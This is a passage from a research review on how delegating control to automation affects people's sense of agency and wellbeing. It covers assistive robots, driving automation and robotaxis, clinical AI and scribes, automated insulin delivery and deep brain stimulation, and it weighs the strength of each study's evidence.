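At α = 0 the person chose the arm's direction, and at α = 1 the computer did. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick. Higher values of α produced shorter paths, but people felt less in control. Across all trials, longer paths went with higher ratings of control (a correlation of 0.52).

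One likely reason for the difference is that the computer's contribution was easier to notice. Participants could see the arm move in a different direction from the one they had asked for, and the more the two directions differed, the lower the ratings were. The researchers had also told them about the assistance and asked them to judge how much they were getting. A shorter path to the can may also not have felt like much of an achievement. The two tasks differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations matters most.

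How much control people feel over an autonomous machine may also depend on who controls its instructions. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their control on a five-point scale. Compared with a robot they steered themselves, the estimated rating was 0.87 points lower for an autonomous robot they had taught, 1.88 points lower for an autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer, and 2.00 points lower for a robot steered by a hired professional. This suggests that people may mind another person's control more than the machine's autonomy, but participants only saw descriptions and a video, and living with such a robot could feel different.

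### Does unreliable help make people feel more in control?

An assistant that is often wrong could strengthen the operator's sense of agency by leaving them more to do, or weaken it by making results harder to predict. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) tested this with a task in which people pressed a left or right arrow key to avoid a cloud of moving dots. They chose the direction in half the trials and had to follow the computer's choice in the other half. The computer was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate. In half the trials, it also displayed how confident it was.

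Each key press produced a sound after a short delay, and participants estimated the delay. When the computer displayed its confidence, the 34 people in the analysis underestimated the delay by 184 milliseconds on average with the least accurate system and 121 milliseconds with the most accurate. Without the display, the system's accuracy made no significant difference to their estimates. Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that people feel more agency with a less reliable system because they put more effort into the task, and that the confidence display helps them judge how much effort it needs.

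But they did not ask participants how much control they felt, and another of their results makes it hard to trust the delay estimates as a substitute. When the computer did not display its confidence, participants underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds when they had to follow its choice and by 121 milliseconds when they chose freely. If stronger binding meant a stronger feeling of control, participants would have felt more in control when they had no choice. It seems more likely that the estimates reflected something else, such as attention or effort. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) also casts doubt on the measure, because it found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer.

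Chen and Zhang asked students directly how much control they felt and found the opposite. In another balloon experiment, 51 students saw a brief warning when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning appeared in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials, and students knew which rate applied. Average ratings of control rose with reliability, from 3.46 to 3.72 to 3.91 out of 7. Chen and Zhang suggest that the results differ because missed warnings affect people differently from false alarms, but the different measures could also explain the conflict. More reliable warnings may also have given students more real influence over their earnings, since a warning helps them judge when to stop.

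People in the dot experiment preferred reliable help, whatever its effect on their sense of agency. They gave the most accurate system an average usefulness score of 67, compared with 45 for the least accurate.

### Raising the feeling without raising influence

A machine can also make people feel more in control without giving them more influence. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle and tried to stop it in a goal area. In 90 of the 105 trials in each block, the computer stopped the circle at a random point near the goal, whatever the participant did. Participants knew that the computer sometimes controlled the circle. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. The flash was unrelated to where the circle stopped.

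After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt they had stopped the circle themselves. The flash raised the average rating in automatic trials from 5.82 to 6.08 in one group of 24 people, and from 5.07 to 5.51 in another. A flash at a random moment lowered the average rating from 5.91 to 5.54. When a separate square flashed above the circle instead, the rating did not change significantly. The flash made no difference in another experiment, in which the key always worked and participants knew it.

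The ratings were already high without the flash. They averaged 5.82 when the key had no effect on the stop, compared with 6.80 in the few trials when it did. The flash closed about a quarter of that gap in the first group and almost a third in the second. Since participants had to guess which trials were automatic, they may have taken the flash as a sign that the key was working. That would explain why the flash made no difference when they already knew the key worked.

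Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped most among people whose sense of agency fell most under automation, with a correlation of 0.43. This may be partly an artifact, because they calculated both the fall and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. If someone happened to rate those trials unusually low, both numbers would go up.

In the automatic trials, participants had no influence over where the circle stopped, with or without the flash. A designer could therefore make operators feel more in control by having a machine react visibly to actions that don't change the result. Nakashima and Kumada warn that this could deceive operators and make them careless. Pagliari and colleagues see a possible benefit, because operators who feel involved may stay alert enough to notice faults and take over. The flash experiments didn't measure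 alertness or how well people took over, so they don't show whether this would happen.

### From laboratory sessions to working life

These experiments show little about whether automation harms wellbeing. Ueda and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and Chen and Zhang's no more than half an hour. Someone who feels less control over a balloon for half an hour has little reason to become stressed or unhappy. Vantrepotte and colleagues tested people for longer, two hours on each of two days, and asked how satisfied they were with the system, but not how they felt in general.

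*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (2025) reviewed 46 studies of people working alongside robots. Most took place in laboratories, and the participants were mainly male university students or laboratory staff rather than factory workers. *The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers' Well-Being* (2026) surveyed 382 migrant factory workers in China. Working with robots was associated with higher wellbeing among those who felt it made their work more decent, but with lower wellbeing among those who feared that robots would replace them. Automation could make workers fear for their jobs without making them feel less in control of their tasks, or the reverse.

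The most relevant recent evidence is a survey of 1,428 Swedish social workers who handle applications for financial aid, reported in *How is automation related to work characteristics and employee well-being?* (Tafvelin, Forsgren and Stenling, 2026). Of the social workers, 345 used automated decision support, which typically analyzes information about applicants and recommends a decision, and 1,083 worked without it. The two groups reported almost the same autonomy in making decisions (an average of 4.19 out of 5 with the software and 4.22 without it), and neither burnout nor vigor differed significantly. Those with the software did report slightly heavier demands, more conflicting expectations, less contact with clients and less support from colleagues.

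With groups this large, the survey would probably have detected a difference in burnout of about 0.17 standard deviations, so a large gap between the groups is unlikely. However, the survey was conducted only once, and offices that adopted the software may already have differed from the others. Social workers also generally kept authority over final decisions. Since the two groups reported almost the same autonomy, their similar burnout scores cannot show whether losing control would have harmed them.

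## What happens to drivers and passengers when the car takes over?

Drivers can hand over a moment of braking, part of the steering or a whole journey. SAE International, an engineering body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could). The person has less to decide at each of these stages:

| Stage | The person decides | The person can only watch |
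|---|---|---|
| Braking or steering help (level 1) | The route and most of the driving | The car's corrections |
| Shared steering (level 1 or 2) | The route, and the direction if they push hard enough | The path the system aims for |
| Supervised automation (level 2) | The destination, and when to step in | The steering and speed, until they step in |
| Robotaxi (level 4) | The destination, the music and the temperature | All of the driving and usually the choice of route |

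### Help that shares the driver's aim

Even occasional help can make drivers feel less in control. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a simulator experiment in which the system steered only when the car strayed from the road. Drivers reported a significantly weaker sense of agency than when they drove manually, probably because they could easily tell when the system intervened.

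In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) tested automatic braking that did what drivers were already trying to do. Nineteen men drove a simulator at about 60 km/h. In each of 40 trials, another car cut in 30 meters ahead and suddenly slowed, and the men had to brake and then follow it at a constant distance. In half the trials, the system started braking 100 milliseconds after the other car slowed, compared with the roughly 700 milliseconds drivers had needed in pilot tests.

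The men rated their control over the car's speed above 5.1 out of 7 on average in every condition, and the ratings did not differ significantly between assisted and manual trials. In the assisted trials, they kept a steadier speed afterwards and rated their own driving higher. But the system slowed the car whether or not they touched the brake, so their braking had much less influence than in the manual trials.

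The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate drop in felt control (about 0.6 standard deviations) but not a small one. The researchers did not tell the men about the help, which lasted four seconds at most, so the men may have mistaken it for their own braking.

The braking help preserved people's sense of control but didn't increase it. The clearest case of help that does increase it is the dot-steering task described earlier, in which the computer ignored people's wrong key presses. Wen, Kuroki and Asama also describe a system that helped people operate a construction machine remotely. Operators felt about as much in control as under manual operation when the system blended an ideal path with their own, but much less when it helped with the goal rather than the path. A machine that works toward the person's goal may therefore still reduce their sense of control if its movements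 no longer resemble theirs.

### When the steering wheel pushes back

With shared steering, the driver and the system both apply turning force to the same wheel. If both steer left, the driver needs less effort. If the driver steers left while the system steers to stay in the lane, the driver has to overpower it and feels the car resisting a movement they intended. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) notes that drivers can always overrule such a system, but may have to fight it when they swerve to avoid something.

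George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured this disagreement as:

conflict = −(driver's torque × system's torque)

Torque to the left counts as positive and torque to the right as negative, so conflict is positive only when the driver and the system steer in opposite directions. A driver who applies 2 newton-meters to the left against the system's 1.5 to the right produces a conflict of 3. The researchers ignored torques below 0.2 newton-meters.

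In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each completed eight automated trials, and in every one the system would have hit a motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. In four trials, the driver and the system steered together. In the other four, the system gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough and gradually took over again after the driver stopped pushing.

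The more conflict there was, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions, although the system followed a fixed path whatever they intended. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between driving behavior and ratings, and this was the only one they confirmed. Its p-value was 0.001, so it would remain significant after correction for 15 tests. In written comments, some drivers complained that forces that opposed their intentions seemed to take control away from them, while others welcomed gentle forces that matched what they wanted to do.

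With shared steering, however, drivers rated their control higher in trials with more conflict, perhaps because they could feel themselves overpowering the system. This result came from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Drivers also reacted faster to the system's failures with shared steering than with traded control, and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist.

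Designers can reduce conflict by having the system change its goal when the driver does. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) describes a lane-keeping system that starts following the new lane when the driver moves toward it. Drivers changed lanes more smoothly with it, but it is unclear whether they felt more in control.

### Supervising a car that drives itself

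At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, while the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. George and colleagues point out that drivers remain legally responsible even though they have much less to do.

People seem to get used to supervising the car. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that users of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, said they had grown more comfortable with repeated use. One recalled a storm in which they could barely see through the windshield but the car "drove perfectly." Such a drive may be reassuring, but a driver who can barely see the road has little chance of catching the car's mistakes. Comfort may also make drivers less ready to act. Wen, Kuroki and Asama cite reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep and evidence that people brake more slowly in an emergency when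 using cruise control.

People can trust a self-driving car and still not want it to drive. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine a self-driving car in two situations: another car merging dangerously on a highway, and the self-driving car slowing down for no obvious reason on a suburban street. People who trusted the car more left more of the driving to it (a correlation of 0.58), and trust in one situation predicted trust in the other (also 0.58). But how much of the driving people left to the car in one situation did not predict how much they left to it in the other (−0.002).

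One participant felt safe but still preferred to take over. The minimax hypothesis cannot easily explain this, since it holds that people want control when they trust themselves more than the alternative. The need for autonomy might explain it, or the person may enjoy driving.

There is little direct evidence on lost enjoyment of driving. In a survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners, reported in JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 30% thought automated vehicles would never be valuable to them. Some may like driving too much to give it up, but the most common concern in the survey was safety.

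### Riding without a driver

Driverless rides are now routine in some cities. The robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 of them in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61% of American drivers were nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier.

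Actual passengers have more mixed feelings. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. One passenger described feeling helpless because they couldn't intervene if something went wrong. Others felt freer than in an ordinary taxi because they could change the music, open a window or talk openly without worrying about the driver. Some also felt safer without a driver who might speed, get tired or start an argument.

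These passengers gained control over the cabin but lost some influence over the trip. A taxi passenger can ask the driver to take another road or stop at a shop, but the robotaxi users couldn't do either. Whether that bothers someone may depend on how they would otherwise have travelled, since a person who usually drives gives up every decision on the road, while a regular taxi passenger gives up only the ability to ask. All 18 interviewees were under 30, and because they had all chosen to ride, the interviews probably underrepresent anxious people.

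People who cannot drive have the most to gain from automated cars, because they have no driving to give up and the cars could give them more say over when and where they travel. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people said they already trust strangers with their lives whenever they travel. One said that if they can't see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless." They also stressed that this trust depends on experience and that even a small lapse could damage it.

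Current robotaxis may not deliver this independence. One of Deng and He's interviewees complained of walking ten or even twenty minutes to a fixed pick-up point, and another noted that a robotaxi cannot help with heavy luggage. Both could be serious obstacles for someone with limited mobility. A blind passenger would also need an alternative to the car's screen.

### Why passengers get sick

Giving up control of the car can also make people physically ill. According to *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, drivers rarely get motion sick, but passengers often do, particularly when they look away from the road.

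The main explanation is that the brain predicts how the body is about to move and compares the prediction with signals from the eyes, the inner ear and the rest of the body:

sensory conflict = sensed motion − expected motion

A driver who is about to turn left knows when the turn will start and how sharp it will be, so their brain predicts the movement accurately and there is little conflict between what they expect and what they sense. A passenger reading a phone doesn't expect the turn, and their inner ear detects it while their eyes see a steady screen. *The role of vision in sensory integration models* explains that such mismatches arise particularly when outside forces move people in ways they can't fully anticipate. Passengers don't have to feel powerless for this to happen, and even someone who is delighted to let the car drive can become nauseous.

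*The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* describes an experiment by Rolnick and Lubow in which people who controlled their own head motion reported less sickness than people who experienced the same motion passively. People who control a movement also know when it will come, so the experiment does not show whether control itself helps. If advance knowledge is enough, as it may have been for the nursing home residents who knew when their visitors would come, a car could reduce sickness by announcing its turns. Researchers are developing sounds, displays and vibrations for this purpose.

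The scale of the problem is uncertain. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* cites an estimate that 6–10% of American adults riding in fully automated vehicles would feel some motion sickness often, usually or always. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios* cites a much higher figure, 46%, from a survey of 4,479 people in five countries, but that figure includes anyone who had been motion sick in the previous five years. People who switch from taxis to robotaxis already had no control over the car's motion, so the added risk falls mainly on drivers who become passengers.

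### Does trust grow with experience?

JD Power (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population. Much of this gap could exist because people who already trust robotaxis are more willing to try one.

Changes within the same person are better evidence. In an earlier JD Power survey, covered in Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride, 51% said they kept their already high trust, and 2% said they lost trust. One of Deng and He's interviewees, who had taken more than 100 rides, worried at first that the car would lose power or signal, but relaxed when this didn't happen. Frequent riders are a biased group, though, since people frightened by their first ride may never take another.

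Trust also depends on how well the car drives. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people trusted an automated car significantly less after a drive in which it made errors than after a flawless one. Trust and comfort also seem to go together. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a study of about 30 people, found a strong negative correlation between discomfort and trust during the drives, but this does not show which one causes the other.

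Public confidence has hardly changed as robotaxis have spread. JD Power's index of comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying them rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in 2024, and was still 39 in 2026. One reason could be that few people have ridden in a robotaxi, if trust grows mainly through riding. Only 5% of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

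### Stop buttons, displays and choices

On one of Deng and He's own rides, the car began driving abnormally slowly. The researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but could not see an emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote operator stopped the car. Nobody told her what had gone wrong. In another company's cars, the researchers found an inconspicuous emergency button above the front passenger seat, with no explanation of what it did.

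A working stop button would give passengers real influence, and it might calm them even if they never pressed it. Most of the evidence so far is about what passengers want. Deng and He describe a usability test in which nine people wanted an easy way to leave the car in an emergency. They also describe a study that identified causes of anxiety and proposed an emergency stop and speed control. Researchers would have to compare rides with and without a stop button to find out whether it reduces anxiety.

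Deng and He cite a study in which detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. They also cite a virtual-reality experiment in which passengers trusted the car more when its display combined text with audio and a human avatar. An explanation can make a sudden stop less alarming, but the passenger still can't influence it.

Explanations may also unsettle people. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), passengers in a simulated automated car pressed a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it significantly more often with some types of explanation than with others, so the content of an explanation seems to matter, as well as whether the car gives one.

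Many of Deng and He's interviewees wanted to choose the route or ask the car to hurry. But one preferred not to set the speed, because she thought she would be to blame if she raised it and the car crashed.

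## What happens to clinicians and patients when AI takes part in care?

Patients often have no say in whether a doctor or hospital delegates part of their care to AI, even though the result affects them. Clinicians share tasks with the software and can usually change or reject its output. The effect on them seems to depend on the task. AI that reads scans or plans treatments takes over some of their judgment, and studies have found mixed results on whether this makes their work easier or harder. Clinicians who hand the paperwork of writing up consultations to AI generally report less exhaustion.

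### AI that shares in clinical judgment

A 2023 survey of 6,726 radiologists in China linked AI use to burnout (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*). Radiologists counted as burned out if a standard questionnaire showed high emotional exhaustion or a detached, cynical attitude toward patients. After the groups were weighted to make them comparable, 40.9% of those who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images were burned out, compared with 38.6% of those who rarely or never did. If AI caused the whole difference, it would add about one case of burnout for every 43 radiologists who used it regularly.

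Radiologists who used AI regularly had 1.17 times the odds of burnout of the comparison group, and consistent users had 1.39 times the odds. But the survey took place only once, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout may lead radiologists to use AI, rather than the reverse.

The survey gives little reason to blame a loss of felt control. In the unweighted data, 78.8% of AI users and 77.3% of non-users reported autonomy at work, and AI users were more likely to feel that their opinions counted (59.7% against 52.3%). The weighted figures, which are almost identical for the two groups, are uninformative because the weighting accounted for the radiologists' views of their working conditions, including control.

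Workload is a more likely explanation. The typical AI user read 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the typical radiologist in the other group. Weighting only narrowed this gap to 120 versus 112.

The link with burnout was strongest among radiologists who knew little about AI, lacked confidence in it or did not want to use it. In this group, the odds of burnout were 2.5 times as high for consistent users as for those who used AI rarely or never. Among more accepting radiologists, they were 1.3 times as high. This fits the idea that delegation does more harm when people don't endorse it. However, people can accept a tool they didn't choose, and exhausted people may view any new software less favorably.

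By contrast, *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes another Chinese survey, of staff at 68 public hospitals, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer were less burned out. This may be because people get used to AI, or because those who dislike it stop using it. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to settle the matter.

Studies of workload also conflict. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI. Most used a questionnaire that asks how demanding a task was, with higher scores meaning more work. Four of the studies compared systems that help with diagnosis or treatment against working without them:

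| AI system | Setting | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on prostate scans | Hospital, 91 cases | 15.7 minutes | 23.1 minutes, with no significant change in workload |
| Sepsis alerts | Children's emergency department, 40 staff | Workload 43 | Workload 57 |
| Advice on massive transfusions | Simulation, 44 staff | Workload 64.5 | Workload 57.1 |
| Pediatric decision support | Simulation, 32 physicians | Mental demand 11.8 | Mental demand 6.3 |

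The two systems that made work easier did so in simulations, where clinicians don't have to deal with alerts throughout a shift. Gong and colleagues suggest that checking an AI system's output is itself a burden, but none of the 21 studies measured that burden with a validated questionnaire. They rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging AI and decision support as very low.

Some clinicians feel better with AI support. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated their wellbeing during patient assessments at 4.7 out of 6 when an AI tool supplied information about the patient, and 3.8 when they relied on ordinary referral information. They also reported more confidence and less uncertainty with the tool. They may have welcomed it because it helped them prepare for a judgment they still made themselves.

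Liability is a separate worry. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility when AI contributed to a bad outcome, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. They also cite evidence that people see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. Some radiologists now spend time explaining in their reports why they disagree with the AI. Radiologists with full authority over the diagnosis can therefore still find it burdensome to overrule the AI.

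### A year of AI-assisted cancer treatment planning

Surveys can miss changes that people notice only gradually. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year studying an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a hospital group with five sites in North America. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched participants think aloud as they worked in 52 sessions.

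By the hospital's measures, the AI system made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some clinicians began to worry about their skills. "My intuition is rusting," one experienced oncologist said. A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand for comparison often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without AI.

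Participants also feared turning into "button-pushers" or "bystanders in their own practice." Ehsan and colleagues describe this as a fear of being hollowed out, of keeping a job that has lost its meaning. The competence and meaning account predicts something similar when delegation takes away a source of pride.

Slower manual planning is a loss of skill. One physicist described a loss of self-efficacy: "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Feeling like a bystander is a loss of the sense of control. Clinicians kept their formal authority, since they could still reject any plan, and one senior oncologist said he ignored the AI in unusual cases. But their real influence probably fell in routine cases, where some admitted to approving plans too quickly.

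Some participants found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which the colleague who best predicted the AI's plan won a coffee. The researchers added a display that showed who had changed earlier plans and why. Participants said seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to accept its plans automatically.

The study shows that these worries can arise among experienced specialists, but not how common they are or how much skill people lose. Nearly all the evidence of lost skill is self-reported. The one direct check was an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI and took longer than they used to. The study had no comparison group working without the system. It also has small reporting inconsistencies, such as quotations from a physicist numbered 14 when it lists only 12.

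### AI that takes notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the medical note, which the clinician checks. The clinician still decides the diagnosis and treatment, so most doctors give up little that they would want to keep.

The best evidence comes from randomized trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which 238 physicians were assigned to use one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Compared with working as usual, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a 0-to-4 scale with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result just missed statistical significance. The effects were modest, but physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

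Saving time may not be the main reason scribes help. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% relative to usual care, while DAX made no significant difference. Yet exhaustion fell at least as much with DAX. Physicians may find it less tiring to talk to patients without typing. They also knew whether they had a scribe, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

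*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a 24-week randomized trial with 66 practitioners. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, which the review describes as nonsignificant. Reducing documentation work may make practitioners' jobs less draining without making them much more rewarding.

Studies without a control group report larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Gong and colleagues list similar before-and-after studies with falls of 7 to 26 percentage points. Clinicians who volunteer may be unusually keen on the technology. People also often start using a new tool when their workload is at its worst, so some would have improved without it.

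Missing answers are another problem. Gong and colleagues list one study as covering 1,430 clinicians, with burnout falling 21 points at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. According to AusDoc's *AI scribes linked to reduced doctor burnout after just six weeks*, the results came from 265 doctors at Mass General Brigham and 62 at another hospital group. If clinicians who disliked the AI scribe were less likely to answer, the true fall would be smaller.

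Not every study shows that AI scribes reduce burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, but their burnout did not change significantly. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 volunteers two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, but the trial had no comparison group without a scribe.

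Gong and colleagues pooled three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). They estimate that the odds ratio in a new setting could range from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply or rise at a hospital that adopts a scribe.

How clinicians use the time an AI scribe saves could matter as much as the amount saved. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes than expected without a scribe. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, and their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly. Under the demand-control model,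 a scribe would bring little relief if employers filled the saved time with more appointments.

Most of this evidence concerns workload and exhaustion. It suggests that delegating paperwork is often a relief, but provides little information about whether clinicians feel more in control of their work.

### Do patients feel heard, and does it change their care?

AI scribes may help patients feel heard. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports on 169 observed consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore. Clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with a scribe and 70% without one. Of 39 patients surveyed after consultations with a scribe, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none expressed discomfort with the technology. The researchers didn't survey patients after consultations without one, so the increase in eye contact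 is the stronger finding.

A patient can feel heard yet have no influence over her later care if what she said doesn't reach the people who decide on it. If she mentions chest pain, the AI scribe leaves it out, and the doctor doesn't notice the omission, she may go home feeling that the doctor listened closely, while the next doctor to read her notes knows nothing about the symptom. Physicians in the randomized trial of DAX and Nabla reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally."

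The same problem arises when AI helps choose the treatment. AI can change whether a patient's circumstances count, even if it doesn't necessarily take a decision away from the patient, since most patients already rely on a doctor to act for them. Ehsan and colleagues give the example of patients from abroad whose visas limit which treatments are practical, which the planning system might not consider. Such a patient can influence the plan only through a clinician who knows about the visa and is willing to change what the AI proposes. If clinicians approve the first plan they see, the patient loses that influence without any sign of it.

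A patient may happily accept an AI recommendation that takes no account of what she told the doctor, or object to one that takes all of it into account.

### Insulin pumps that decide the dose

Many times a day, people with type 1 diabetes have to judge how much insulin they need. Automated systems take over much of this work by using a sensor to measure glucose, an algorithm to calculate the dose and a pump to deliver it. Most current systems still require users to enter their meals, but fully automated ones don't.

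Many users of automated insulin systems are relieved to give up decisions about dosing. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, everyone interviewed said that a fully automated system had made diabetes less of a burden. They described better sleep, less worry about meals and a feeling of being "on holiday from diabetes."

In the same study's questionnaires, neither distress about diabetes nor confidence in dealing with low blood sugar differed significantly between the automated system and usual care. At most 17 people completed each questionnaire in each period, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Confidence was the measure closest to a feeling of control, and there is no clear sign that people lost that feeling when they stopped choosing their own doses.

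Families can benefit too. *Psychosocial Outcomes with the Omnipod® 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* followed 83 children and 42 adolescents for three months. Caregivers of the younger children reported better sleep, greater wellbeing and more confidence in managing low blood sugar. The study had no control group, but the results are plausible because a parent who trusts the pump has less reason to get up at night to check on a child.

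Patients can take time to trust a machine with their care. One 18-year-old in *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* said, "Letting the machine think for me was a big adjustment." Another participant kept pricking her finger to check the readings until she learned from experience that the system worked. Both had well-controlled diabetes, and people whose pumps work less well may never come to trust them.

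In *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Nefs (2022) reports that some people stop using the algorithm soon after they get it because of technical frustrations, discomfort from wearing the device, or disappointment with their glucose levels or the work still required. Nefs also warns of overreliance and deskilling. Someone who has forgotten how to calculate a dose could be in danger if the pump fails.

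Insulin users and radiation oncologists both risk losing skills, but insulin users seem much happier to delegate. One likely reason is that calculating doses is a chore for most people with diabetes, while planning treatments is part of an oncologist's expertise. Insulin users also benefit directly when the pump works well. They give up control over each dose and may gain control over their sleep, meals and plans, which is broadly consistent with Bandura's idea of proxy agency.

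### Brain stimulation and the sense of self

Deep brain stimulation raises a more unusual concern because it can change how people feel and behave, as well as what they have to do. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease and sometimes for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A clinician chooses the settings for conventional stimulation, but self-adjusting stimulators change the pulses in response to brain activity, without the patient approving each change. A patient whose mood suddenly lifts might wonder whether the change came from them or the device.

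Much of the interview evidence comes from people with conventional stimulators or with implants that only predict seizures, so it may not apply to devices that adjust themselves. *Embodiment and Estrangement* describes the first six people to receive a seizure-predicting implant, four of whom felt more in control of their daily activities. One of those four also felt that the device had become part of them and that they had a new identity, so a person can feel more in control and still feel that they are becoming someone else.

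Self-estrangement, the feeling of no longer being oneself, is not always unwelcome. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* discusses a study of Parkinson's patients by Gilbert and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel powerless and feel that their self has got worse. In restorative estrangement, the change is equally involuntary but seems to bring back the person they were before the disease.

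Many patients treated with deep brain stimulation describe something like recovery. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, one of whom said, "I am back again: I can feel myself again." *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* followed six patients from before surgery until nine months after stimulation began. Those who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before their illness, but still far from who they wanted to be.

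Researchers disagree about how common harmful estrangement is. Some have reported patients who felt they had lost their true self or become a machine, but in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, participants felt more like themselves and were not troubled by having a device in the brain. One called himself a cyborg without feeling lost, and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

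Researchers disagree partly over what counts as estrangement. A Parkinson's patient who feels like their old self again would count as estranged under Gilbert and colleagues' definition, but would be evidence against estrangement for researchers who use the word only for feeling alienated. Comparison is also difficult because severe depression or Parkinson's disease can change a person's sense of self before any surgery.

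The samples are also too small to give a reliable rate. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists interview studies with as few as 6 or 10 participants. If one person in a random sample of six reported a new identity, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from under 1% to 64%. Real samples are not random, since researchers may seek out striking cases and people who did badly may decline to take part.

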